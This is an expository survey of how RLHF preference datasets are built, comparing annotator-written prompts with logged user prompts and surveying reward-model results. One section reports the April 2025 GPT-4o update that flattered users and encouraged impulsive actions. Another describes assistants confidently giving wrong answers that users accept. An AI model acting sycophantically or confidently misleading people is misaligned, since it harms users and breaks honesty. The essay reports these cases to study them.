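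OpenAI selected its annotators partly for their ability to recognize and respond to sensitive material. In the screening test, this meant anything that could cause strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political text. But the annotators rarely included such material when asked to invent a task.

The other collections show a similar pattern. OpenAI's filter flags hardly any messages in Dolly and Open Assistant, but 3 to 6 percent of those in the two logs from free sites. ShareGPT, whose users chose which conversations to publish, is an exception. The filter flags 0.16 percent of its messages, a lower rate than in Open Assistant.

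The difference in ambiguity is smaller, especially on InstructGPT's validation sets, where 6.3 percent of annotator-written prompts and 8.4 percent of customer prompts were ambiguous. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that WildChat also contains ambiguous requests, as well as messages that switch between languages. Annotators and customers set explicit constraints at nearly the same rate, so the customers' prompts weren't just vaguer versions of the annotators' prompts.

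Spelling and style are harder to compare, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a real user's prompt. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built a test of political bias from 1.77 million opening prompts and kept the original spelling and capitalization. One of their templates asks for a "poeem" and another for "a very bad and chaotic rap". But they pooled the open chat logs with conversations from Anthropic's annotators and from PRISM, whose participants also wrote prompts for a research project. Their examples therefore show how people type to chatbots, but not whether annotators type differently.

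### The same game with players and paid workers

A role-playing game from Facebook's AI researchers provides a closer comparison of how the two groups write. LIGHT is set in a medieval fantasy world. Participants receive a character with a backstory and a location, and their task is to say what the character would say. The researchers first paid 1,052 crowdworkers to write such dialogues. They later released the game to the public and advertised it online, and 13,188 people played it for fun. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020), in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, compared the words that the two groups used:

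| Theme | Players' use of the word, relative to the workers' |
|---|---|
| Slang | "ur" 93 times as frequent, "u" 28, "dude" 6, "yo" 5 |
| Friendly gestures | "smiles" 12.9, "nods" 10.9, "kiss" 6.1, "hug" 3.7 |
| Violence | "stab" 8.5, "dagger" 6.1, "club" 5.5, "kills" 4.9 |
| Adventure | "quest" 5.4, "adventure" 2.5, "mission" 2.1 |
| Farewells | "goodbye" 4, "bye" 4 |
| Village and farm life | "peasant" and "fields" half as frequent; "farm", "crops" and "harvest" just over half |
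| Passing time | "week", "year" and "days" about half as frequent |

Players also used some emojis, while the workers used none. Their lines were about a third shorter on average.

Shuster and colleagues think that players wanted excitement, while workers were content to discuss dull subjects such as taxes or last year's harvest. That seems plausible, since a bored player can leave, but a bored worker has to finish the task to be paid. It also suggests that authored prompts can overrepresent some subjects, since the workers wrote about farms more than the voluntary players did.

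Workers talked with other people, while players talked with a model, which may have encouraged players to write carelessly or test its limits. Players also earned stars for lines that a model rated as likely in context. Because the first models were trained on the workers' dialogues, this scoring probably rewarded players for sounding like workers, yet large differences remained. The slang ratios also need some caution, because if workers almost never wrote "ur", even modest use by players would produce a very large ratio.

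These lines are dialogue in a fantasy game, not requests for help, so words like "dagger" are unlikely to come up often with a chatbot. The result that seems most likely to carry over to chat assistants is that people who write by choice pick different subjects and spell less carefully than people who write for pay.

### What comparisons of preference datasets can show

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyzed seven preference datasets, focusing more on the answers and judgments than on the prompts. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the difference between the two lists in every pair. A small neural network (a sparse autoencoder) broke each dataset's differences down into 32 recurring features, of which about four were active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, such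 as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

People preferred different kinds of answers in different datasets. Visitors to LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, disliked refusals, which lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Flippant jokes helped on LMArena and Reddit but hurt in Anthropic's data. An informal tone was popular on LMArena, while in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature in the comparison.

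Reddit and LMArena consistently differed from Anthropic's data, PRISM and Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset with annotators in five countries. People used Reddit and LMArena for their own reasons, while those who contributed to the other three datasets were taking part in research projects. Different needs could explain some of the disagreement. A visitor who wants an erotic story gets nothing from a refusal, while an annotator who asks for a burglary plan for a safety test doesn't need the plan. But the instructions, answers and judges also differed, and Anthropic designed part of its task to measure harm.

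Inferring differences between prompts from differences between answers is risky. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model refused to respond, while Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as whether travel advice favored luxury or a low budget. Movva and colleagues attribute this contrast to how the researchers generated the answers. PRISM used 21 different models, while Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values. Movva and colleagues' analysis leaves out mathematics and code, so it provides little evidence about the technical requests that are common in many logs.

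### Writing for pay instead of out of need

Annotators write prompts for pay, and many never use the answers. Researchers noticed the effects in question answering before chat assistants were common. Paid workers wrote the questions in the SQuAD dataset (2016) about Wikipedia articles they had read, while Google took the questions in Natural Questions (2019) from anonymized search logs.

SQuAD workers wrote questions while looking at the article, so they could easily ask something it answered and borrow its wording. Someone who types a question into a search engine may not know whether an answer exists or which words it would contain. In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (2020), de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning argue that SQuAD's workers had no need for the information, so it is unclear whether their questions resemble those of people who do. They call this a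 problem of ecological validity, the degree to which findings carry over to naturally occurring situations.

Questions about photographs illustrate the difference. The needs of people with visual impairments partly inspired VQA, a 2015 dataset, but sighted workers wrote its questions. The VizWiz project later collected questions from blind people about photographs they had taken with their phones. These questions were conversational and sometimes incomplete, and almost all of them started with "what". Answering 21 percent of them required reading text in the picture. A sighted person seldom needs to ask what a label says, and so may not think of the question.

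Many of the blind users' photographs were also too blurry or badly aimed to show the answer. VQA's workers received good photographs, so a model trained on their questions had little chance to learn to recognize when a picture doesn't contain the answer. De Vries and colleagues report that models built for VQA did poorly on VizWiz, especially on questions that required reading.

### Instructions, examples and missing context

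The instructions annotators have just read also influence what they write. VQA's instructions told workers to "stump this smart robot" with a question that any person could easily answer. This produces hard questions, but people seldom want to stump a device they rely on. In MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about booking hotels and restaurants, workers followed a written script. One script called for a Chinese restaurant in the south of town, and the worker wrote, "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese". De Vries and colleagues think most people would just say "Chinese food". Other workers copied parts of their scripts word for word, including the grammatical errors.

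Instructions for preference data can similarly affect which subjects people choose. PRISM's researchers encouraged people to discuss contentious topics, and about 4 percent of its answer pairs showed a feature that Movva and colleagues describe as giving substantive information about abortion. Röttger and colleagues classified only about 2 percent of their 1.77 million opening prompts as relating to any political issue. The two figures measure different things, and the real political share is probably higher because Röttger and colleagues had first removed prompts in other languages. Even so, ordinary chatbot use is unlikely to come close to PRISM's concentration on one political subject.

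*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes how annotators for Community Alignment judged answers to prompts the researchers supplied before writing their own. This helps annotators understand the task, but it also shows them what an acceptable prompt looks like. Comparing their prompts with those of people who started by writing their own would show how strongly the supplied prompts influenced them.

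An annotator usually has no unfinished report, confusing email or broken program at hand. Even so, by the estimates above, InstructGPT's annotators wrote requests that depended on supplied information more often than customers did. But many of those requests were probably few-shot templates, and the annotator could make up the tweets or reviews in them. Invented material is unlikely to have the contradictions, missing pages and irrelevant details of a real document. An annotator who makes up a review to illustrate "negative" will also tend to make it clearly negative.

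Earlier messages are another kind of context. Researchers in the 1980s studied people who believed they were typing to a computer system or were taking part in a simulation of one. One participant asked for the largest disk under $40,000 and then wrote only "The largest under $50 000?", leaving out words that were clear from the previous question. According to de Vries and colleagues, people tended to write such fragments even when told to make every request complete. In a small 2006 study of conversations with a database, 36 percent of questions depended on earlier exchanges.

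Live writing restores some of this context, since annotators can say "make it shorter" about an answer they have just read. But they seldom return to a project from last week or paste in an answer that failed when they tried it at work, because they normally only have to judge answers, not use them.

### Embarrassment

Annotators may avoid subjects that they don't want an employer to associate with them. InstructGPT's annotators wrote almost no sensitive prompts, possibly for this reason or possibly because they assumed that OpenAI wanted ordinary tasks.

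Rules for annotators can also make their prompts differ from those of real users. Community Alignment told annotators not to put personally identifiable information in their prompts, which protects their privacy and makes the data easier to publish. But a user asking for help with a dispute between relatives might include names, places and a pasted message, which a careful annotator would leave out or replace.

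A developer can ask annotators for sensitive prompts, as Anthropic did in its red-teaming task. But people paid to provoke a harmful answer have a different aim from people who want the answer for themselves. Attempts to obtain dangerous instructions would also show little about how an assistant should respond to sexual requests like those in WildChat, or to someone who describes abuse and wants advice.

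### When a few people write most of the prompts

Even annotators with varied interests have writing habits, and those habits shape the data more when fewer people write the prompts. Anthropic's 2022 data contains more than 160,000 comparisons from 143 people, an average of more than 1,100 each. LMSYS-Chat-1M averages fewer than five conversations per IP address.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether models learn such habits. They used the language model BERT and three datasets of questions or sentences written by crowdworkers. When trained to identify the writer, BERT recognized the five most prolific writers in one dataset, CommonsenseQA, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 (1 is perfect). On MNLI, a far larger dataset, its scores for individual writers were below 0.5.

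They then trained BERT on examples from some writers and tested it on others. On OpenBookQA, which has 5,457 questions by 84 workers, accuracy for all five groups of unfamiliar writers was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than with a random split of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for about half of the groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI.

A new writer might simply write harder questions. To check this, the researchers took a prolific writer whose examples were all in the test set and moved up to 30 percent of them into the training set without changing its size. If the questions were just hard, training on some of them should not have helped much with the rest. Accuracy rose quickly on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, by 10 to 20 points. It barely changed on MNLI, possibly because that dataset has about 400,000 examples and depends less on a few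 writers.

This is good evidence that models can learn a writer's habits, but the effect may be smaller in preference data. OpenBookQA's workers wrote the wrong answer options as well as the questions, so BERT could learn how a particular worker writes wrong answers. In preference data, models usually write both answers. Current models are also much more capable than BERT and may generalize better to unfamiliar writers.

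Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training and test data, much as OpenAI split InstructGPT's customer prompts by organization.

Recruiting more writers also reduces the influence of individual habits. Community Alignment had 3,603 annotators, and the median annotator completed 26 conversations. The most active completed 249, a tiny share of the dataset. All of the annotators still read the same instructions, however.

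### The case for writing prompts on purpose

Developers may want authored prompts to differ from logged ones in some ways, such as by making clearer requests, posing harder problems or covering subjects that current users rarely raise.

*IndoPref* (2025), a preference dataset for Indonesian, shows how commissioning prompts can broaden a collection. Its designers chose categories that included translation, summarization, analysis and safety. They used real articles and essays for some tasks and had native speakers write many other prompts from scratch to make them original and culturally relevant. A mostly English log could take a long time to accumulate enough prompts like these. If the developer's assistant is bad at Indonesian, Indonesian speakers may not use it often enough to supply them.

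Another reason to commission prompts is to get hard ones. To find challenging questions for a benchmark, Zheng and colleagues had language models score users' prompts from Chatbot Arena and kept 200 of the best. They looked for prompts that combine several skills, such as a request to explain gravity to a ten-year-old with a simple example, and rejected those that were too simple or too narrow. A log can supply hard prompts, but the developer has to find them among many easy ones and can't ask for more of a particular type. An annotator with the right expertise can write ten variations on a problem that the model has just failed.

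Clear prompts make comparisons easier to interpret. If a user writes two words and the annotator has to guess what they mean, the annotator's choice may reflect the guess more than the quality of the answers. But assistants also have to deal with unclear requests, and an assistant trained without them has few chances to learn when to ask a question and when to make a reasonable assumption.

Deliberate coverage can also make prompts sound unnatural. For Spider, a dataset of questions about databases, 11 computer science students wrote 20 to 50 questions for each of 200 databases. The questions covered a required range of patterns in SQL, a language for querying databases, but some read like translated SQL. One includes the phrase "the customers who bought product 'food' at least once", which uses the database's own labels. A shop manager with the same question would probably phrase it differently.

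Writers who have read real traffic can avoid some of this. OpenAI's researchers knew what InstructGPT's customers sent, and the examples they made up to resemble it include a question about "the indiginous people of New Zealand" and the fragment "start with where". Showing annotators a sample of logged prompts could help them do the same, although they might copy the sample's subjects as well as its style.

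## Who can judge answers to a prompt someone else wrote?

The person who writes a prompt knows what they want from it. When annotators write prompts live, they also judge the answers, but they may have no use for them. A logged prompt comes from a user who needed the answer, but the developer usually pays someone else to judge it, and that person has to guess what the user wanted.

### One request, three possible judges

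Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter and writes, "Can you fix this?" One answer corrects two spelling mistakes and a verb. The other rewrites the whole letter in a more confident tone. The user has worked on the letter for a week and wants only the errors gone, so they would pick the first answer.

An annotator who finds this request in a log sees a rather flat letter and two answers. They may well pick the rewrite because it seems to do much more. An annotator who had written the same prompt would know whether they wanted corrections or a rewrite. But they probably made the letter up and won't send it, so they have little reason to care whether the new version still sounds like them.

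Guessing can also make the data look more certain than it should. Suppose 70 percent of users who send this request want a rewrite and 30 percent want corrections. Annotators can't tell these users apart, so most will choose the more common reading. The table is based on the assumption that they pick the rewrite 95 percent of the time.

| Invented figures | Users judge | Annotators judge |
|---|---|---|
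| Comparisons the rewrite wins | 70% | 95% |
| Score lead the reward model learns for the rewrite | 0.85 | 2.94 |
| How often two judges agree | 58% | 90.5% |
| How often the choice matches what the user wanted | 100% | 68% |

The score leads come from the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a win rate of $p$ corresponds to a lead of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The annotators agree with each other far more often than the users do, but they choose the wrong answer for about a third of users. Their higher agreement also gives their preferred answer a larger lead, which pushes the policy harder toward rewriting every letter.

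### Guessing and skipping at OpenAI

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a user's intention could differ from what an annotator inferred from the prompt alone. InstructGPT's annotators also couldn't see where an answer would appear. Some customers were building products for other people, so an annotator could guess correctly what the customer wanted and still pick an answer poorly suited to the customer's users.

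OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations gave annotators some help with guessing what the user wanted. A good answer should address the question the user meant to ask, even if they asked it badly. It shouldn't assume that "football" means American football, or invent facts for an email reply, such as that the sender is free next weekend. Annotators could use these rules to mark down a rewritten cover letter that added a job the applicant never mentioned, but not to tell whether the user wanted a rewrite. For borderline cases, OpenAI told annotators to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task, which substitutes the annotator's taste for the user's.

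OpenAI also told annotators to skip prompts when the task was very unclear. In the test set, 7.9 percent of prompts (about 250 of 3,196) are labeled "intent unclear", which is separate from the "ambiguous" label OpenAI used for its training data. The 7.9 percent isn't a skip rate, and if annotators skipped the least clear prompts before labeling them, the share of unclear requests in the original traffic was higher.

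Skipping unclear prompts keeps wild guesses out of the data, but it also removes requests that real users make. People write unclear prompts because they don't know the technical term, are using a second language, or think the assistant remembers yesterday's conversation. OpenAI also generally told annotators to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for, which probably removed some specialized questions. For simple instructions in languages they didn't speak, annotators sometimes used a translation service instead of skipping.

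When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the false premise and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model has this weakness because few of its training prompts contained false premises. An assistant that rarely trains on unclear requests might similarly learn to guess what the user means when it should ask for clarification.

Newer assistants still guess what a user means fairly often. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) gave 2,000 prompts from single-message WildChat conversations to current models and had AI annotators label problems in the answers. The annotators judged that Claude Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without clarifying the request in 21.7 percent of cases, compared with 39.5 percent for the original ChatGPT answers. These figures don't show whether skipped training prompts contributed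 to this guessing.

### What agreement rates measure

InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63 percent of the time. Most of InstructGPT's comparison prompts came from customers and Anthropic's came from annotators, so logged prompts might seem easier to judge.

However, the two figures measure different things. OpenAI measured agreement among people who had not written the prompts, and they could agree by making the same wrong guess about what the writer wanted, as in the cover letter example. Anthropic measured agreement between the worker who wrote each prompt and a researcher. Some of the disagreement may have come from researchers misreading what the worker wanted, and some from workers judging carelessly.

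OpenAI selected its training annotators partly for agreeing with researchers, while Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement. Selection can't fully explain the gap in agreement rates, though, because a separate group of OpenAI annotators who had taken no screening test agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Anthropic's figure comes from only about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspect were unrepresentative. The answers may also have been closer in quality in one project than in the other.

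People disagree about answers even when the task is clear. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI project on summarization, in which researchers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. The researchers all knew the task was to produce a good summary, so much of the disagreement in preference data probably has little to do with guessing what the prompt's writer wanted.

Researchers could isolate the effect of guessing what a user wanted by having users and outsiders judge the same answers to the users' own prompts. If two outsiders agree 75 percent of the time but an outsider and the user agree only 65 percent of the time, the outsiders probably share a misunderstanding. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one annotator, so they can't be used to measure even ordinary disagreement between annotators.

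### PRISM: participants judge their own conversations

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and paid them £9 an hour. Of these, 1,396 held a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about the participant's values and two about a controversial subject.

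Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which then gave two answers at each turn. The researchers gave no definition of a good answer, so the ratings reflect the participants' own standards.

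People who judge answers to their own prompts don't have to guess what someone else meant, but Kirk and colleagues report that their preferences still differed when the prompt was the same. One group of nearly identical prompts, which asked whether God exists, included seven religious and seven nonreligious participants. In the US sample, the most popular model won only 45 percent of the time when participants saw it alongside three others, compared with 25 percent by chance.

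The researchers also simulated letting small groups choose one model for everyone. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to choose a model that the wider population rated poorly. When only men chose, the result tended to be worse for everyone else. A developer that lets prompt authors judge still has to decide how to combine their judgments.

PRISM doesn't show how people judge answers they need. Its participants were paid for a survey and conversations that together took an average of 70 minutes. The models were also told to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so participants rarely had to judge a long report or a complete program.

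### Finding the users who pay attention

When ChatGPT shows users two answers and asks which they prefer, the users know what they wanted and often know more about the subject than a general annotator would. But nobody pays them to choose carefully, and some may click at random to get back to their work. As with live writing, a developer can't easily test them with questions that have known answers.

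Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find careless users by having a stronger and a weaker model supply the two answers. Someone who reads both should pick the stronger model more often than someone who clicks at random. Their model of user $j$ is

$$P(\text{user } j \text{ picks the stronger model}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and $\eta_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (random clicks) to 1 (full attention). If $\mu$ is 0.74, a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 would pick it in about 27.

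The developer can see users' clicks but not how attentive the users were. Cai and Li's algorithm starts with an initial estimate of how attentiveness is distributed among users. It then estimates each person's attentiveness from their choices, updates the distribution to fit, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. The developer can then discard comparisons from the least attentive users.

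Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. When a simulated user was paying attention, a reward model made the choice, and otherwise the choice was random. The researchers then trained a small assistant with DPO on the resulting comparisons. This table shows how often the trained assistant beat the original on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset:

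| Models that supplied the answers | $\mu$ | All users kept | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

In another test, where four fifths of users were almost fully attentive, filtering raised the win rate from 63 to 67 percent. As expected, filtering had no effect when both answers came from the same model, since careful users then had no reason to favor either side.

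The results show that the method can work if users behave as the formula assumes, but real users might not. The main experiments assume that $\mu$ is the same for everyone, but a careful user might prefer the weaker model's shorter answers, or ask about something both models handle equally well. That person's choices would look random, and the developer would discard them. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account. The method also requires the developer to show people answers from a model it knows is worse.

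### Using complaints as judgments

Users also judge answers without being asked. If the assistant rewrites the cover letter and the user replies, "No, just fix the spelling", the reply shows what the original request meant.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned such replies into preference data. It used GPT-4 to search 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. About 12.8 percent of the conversations contained one or the other, with dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447.

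In the main version of the method, the answer that drew the complaint becomes the rejected answer, and the conversation before it becomes the prompt. GPT-4 summarizes what the user wanted, for example "corrections only", and writes the preferred answer to follow that summary. In another version, the model being trained writes both answers and receives the summary only when writing the preferred one. The main version contains 20,281 comparisons, and the other contains 9,194 to 11,509 for each of three smaller models.

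The user in these comparisons never saw the preferred answer, so GPT-4 is partly guessing what would have satisfied them. In a sample that GPT-4 checked against the summaries, just over 70 percent of its own new answers fit the user's wishes better than the rejected answers did. Only about 50 percent of smaller models' answers did, so the researchers removed the ones that failed the check.

Shi and colleagues compared the resulting assistants with others trained on UltraFeedback prompts, for which GPT-4 had picked the better answers without any user feedback. On held-out WildFeedback prompts, a Llama 3 model trained on GPT-4's WildFeedback answers won 45.5 percent of comparisons with its UltraFeedback counterpart and lost 38.8 percent. GPT-4 was the judge, and the win rate rose to 50.8 percent when it also received the summary of what the user wanted. Results on public benchmarks were less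 consistent, and a Qwen 2 model trained on GPT-4's WildFeedback answers scored slightly lower than its UltraFeedback counterpart on two of four measures. Because the training sets differed in both prompts and feedback, these tests can't show how much the users' complaints contributed.

Complaints overrepresent dissatisfied users. In the cover letter example, the 30 percent who wanted corrections might complain about a rewrite, while most of the 70 percent who wanted one would accept it without replying. A dataset built from complaints could teach the assistant that "Can you fix this?" always means corrections. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also warn that some users ask for things a developer shouldn't teach, such as "unfiltered" answers, and told the models to keep the preferred answers safe.

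Many dissatisfied users don't complain either. Potts and Sudhof had a model look for failures in 100,000 English WildChat conversations and found them in 63 percent. In 79 percent of those failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Most of the conversations had only one user message, but even in longer ones, users gave no overt sign of about half the failures. The rates are uncertain because a model had to infer the failures, and someone who leaves abruptly may have what they came for.

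Users were also more likely to stay silent about failures in some tasks than in others. They pointed out failures most often in software development, where it is easy to notice that a program doesn't run. In creative writing, the assistant often pursued a different goal from the user's without either side mentioning it. Data from follow-up messages would therefore contain many corrections to code but few to stories that weren't what the user wanted.

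### Flattery and answers users can't check

Even an attentive user who explains exactly what they want may be a poor judge of whether an answer is true, because people often ask questions they don't know the answer to. Potts and Sudhof call one of the most common failures in their data "the confidence trap", in which the assistant confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it.

Paid annotators can also miss errors. Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. In one test, a reward model trained on their choices scored a fluent explanation of US presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors much higher than an honest "I don't know". Researchers had written both answers, so they may have differed from those in the reward model's training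 data. An annotator who knew the subject could have caught the error, even without having written the question.

Users may also reward answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

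The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem because it can favor agreeable answers. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

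User judgments also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. A small number of users tested the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but the company went with the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking a release over concerns like the testers', even when tests with users look good.

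## Do reward models learn more from logged prompts?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that answers this question. Several studies are relevant, but in each one the answers, the judges or the amount of data changed along with the prompts.

### The experiment that would answer it

Researchers could collect 20,000 annotator-written prompts and 20,000 logged ones and have the same models answer all of them. One group of annotators, who had written none of the prompts, would compare the responses to both sets under the same instructions. The researchers would then train a reward model on each set of comparisons, starting from the same language model, and test both reward models on held-out comparisons from both sets.

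The answering models have to be the same because, as LeVine and colleagues found, unfamiliar answers can reduce a reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts do. The judges have to be the same because users and annotators differ in other ways besides what they know about the prompt. For example, some users may click at random, the problem Cai and Li tried to correct.

Annotators who write prompts live know what they meant, and using outside judges for both sets gives up that advantage. A developer might prefer to compare live writing and logged prompts as each is used in practice, but that would not isolate the effect of the prompts.

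The researchers would also have to decide whether to match the two sets by task, language and length. Comparing unmatched sets would measure what a developer gains or loses by switching sources. Matching them would narrow the test to whether a reward model learns more from a request by someone who needs the answer than from an invented request of the same type.

The experiment yields four accuracies. Let $\mathrm{acc}(l,a)$ be the accuracy of the reward model trained on logged prompts and tested on authored ones, and define the other three in the same way. Then

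$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{acc}(l,l) - \mathrm{acc}(a,l) + \mathrm{acc}(l,a) - \mathrm{acc}(a,a)\big]$$

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{acc}(l,l) - \mathrm{acc}(a,l) + \mathrm{acc}(a,a) - \mathrm{acc}(l,a)\big]$$

$G$ is the advantage of training on logged prompts, averaged over both tests, and $M$ is the advantage of training on the same kind of prompt as the test. If $G$ were clearly positive, logged prompts would be the better choice even for a test of authored prompts. If $G$ were near zero and $M$ were large, the developer should train on whatever kind of prompt the assistant will receive.

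Le and colleagues' comparison of HelpSteer3 with Anthropic's helpfulness data has this form but lacks the controls. From their figures, $G$ is almost exactly zero and $M$ is about 11.5 points. The datasets also differed in their answers and labeling rules, and a disadvantage from those differences could hide a real advantage for one kind of prompt.

Detecting a small advantage would take a large test set. An accuracy of 70 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 points with 1,000 test comparisons and about 0.5 points with 10,000.

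### Many datasets, one recipe

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same method to train a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and mixtures. They tested all the models on seven benchmarks, one of which measures how well a reward model predicts the votes of Chatbot Arena visitors.

| Training data | Who wrote the prompts | Who judged the answers | Average over seven benchmarks | Test on Arena votes |
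|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Chatbot users | Paid annotators | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mostly chatbot users | Paid annotators | 63.6 | 61.5 |
| Arena, 55,000 votes | Visitors | The same visitors | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| Arena, 100,000 votes | Visitors | The same visitors | 61.7 | 69.4 |
| Magpie (Llama 3.1 version) | A language model | A reward model | 67.0 | 61.7 |
| Anthropic's harmlessness and red-teaming data | Paid annotators | Paid annotators | 44.8 | 41.9 |

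Reward models trained on the four datasets of logged prompts score between 61.7 and 68.2, so a dataset's prompt source is a poor guide to how good a reward model trained on it will be. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 both came from NVIDIA and combine logged prompts with paid judges, but their scores differ by 4.6 points. Magpie, whose prompts were not written by people, scored higher than three of the four logged-prompt datasets.

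Of the 39 sets, the two made up of Arena votes gave the best results on the Arena test, despite their low averages. This fits the idea that matching training data to the test matters more than any general advantage of either source, but here both the prompts and the judges matched.

Anthropic's row represents annotator-written prompts poorly because it covers only the harm-related part of the data. Liu and colleagues give no separate result for the helpfulness comparisons, which would be fairer to compare with HelpSteer3.

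Training on logged prompts can also give a reward model an unfair advantage on some tests. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that 42 of its dataset's prompts share a sequence of at least seven words with a prompt in RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models. The likely reason is that both drew on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The overlap is small, and the answers came from different models, so a reward model could not memorize which answer won.

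Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, come closer to comparing datasets of equal size. They trained reward models on samples of various sizes from Anthropic's data, Arena votes, UltraFeedback and SafeRLHF. At every sample size, the models trained on Anthropic's data scored highest on RewardBench's reasoning tasks, those trained on UltraFeedback scored highest on chat, and those trained on SafeRLHF scored highest on safety.

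Arena votes led in none of those categories, but the logged prompts may not be the reason. The researchers dropped every example longer than 512 tokens, which probably removed many of the prompts in which users paste in documents or code. They report the lead in reasoning for reward models built on Llama 2's chat version, which Meta had already trained on part of Anthropic's data. The datasets also differed in their answers, since Anthropic's pairs came from one family of models and were often very similar, while the Arena's came from many models.

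### WildReward: users' reactions as labels

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained reward models on about 186,000 exchanges from WildChat, using the user's next message as evidence of how good the previous answer was. They did not hire annotators or collect pairs of answers.

In a sample of 10,000 messages, about 82 percent expressed no clear opinion, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. The researchers used the language model gpt-oss-120b to sort the full set into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They then relabeled as positive about 12,310 neutral messages that closely resembled a nearby positive message in the same conversation, and discarded the remaining neutral ones.

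The labels do not reflect only the users' judgments. When a message was unclear, the instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to assess the answer and mark it as positive if good or as a rejection if poor. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

The prompts are also a selection from WildChat. Peng and colleagues kept only English and Chinese prompts, and removed requests that needed images, tools or outside documents, as well as messages of fewer than five words. The length rule would have excluded a prompt like "Tourism marriage", which NVIDIA's annotators had to judge.

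Because each exchange has one answer, the pairwise loss does not apply. The researchers numbered the four remaining levels from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction) and trained the model to estimate the probability that an answer's level $y$ exceeds 1, 2 and 3. The score for an exchange $x$ is the expected level:

$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y > k \mid x)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is 2.5. Unlike scores learned from pairs, these scores are meant to be comparable across prompts, so they are useful for setting one quality threshold for all answers. But the model could also learn that some kinds of request draw complaints however good the answer is.

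### How WildReward compares

Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight conventional reward models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. The last column adds a model that Liu and colleagues built from Qwen3 8B, which is also WildReward's base model, using 26 million preference pairs.

| Test (percent correct) | WildReward 8B | Eight conventional models | Liu and colleagues' Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
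| RewardBench | 86.0 | 84.8 to 95.1 | 93.7 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 70.5 to 92.2 | 91.9 |
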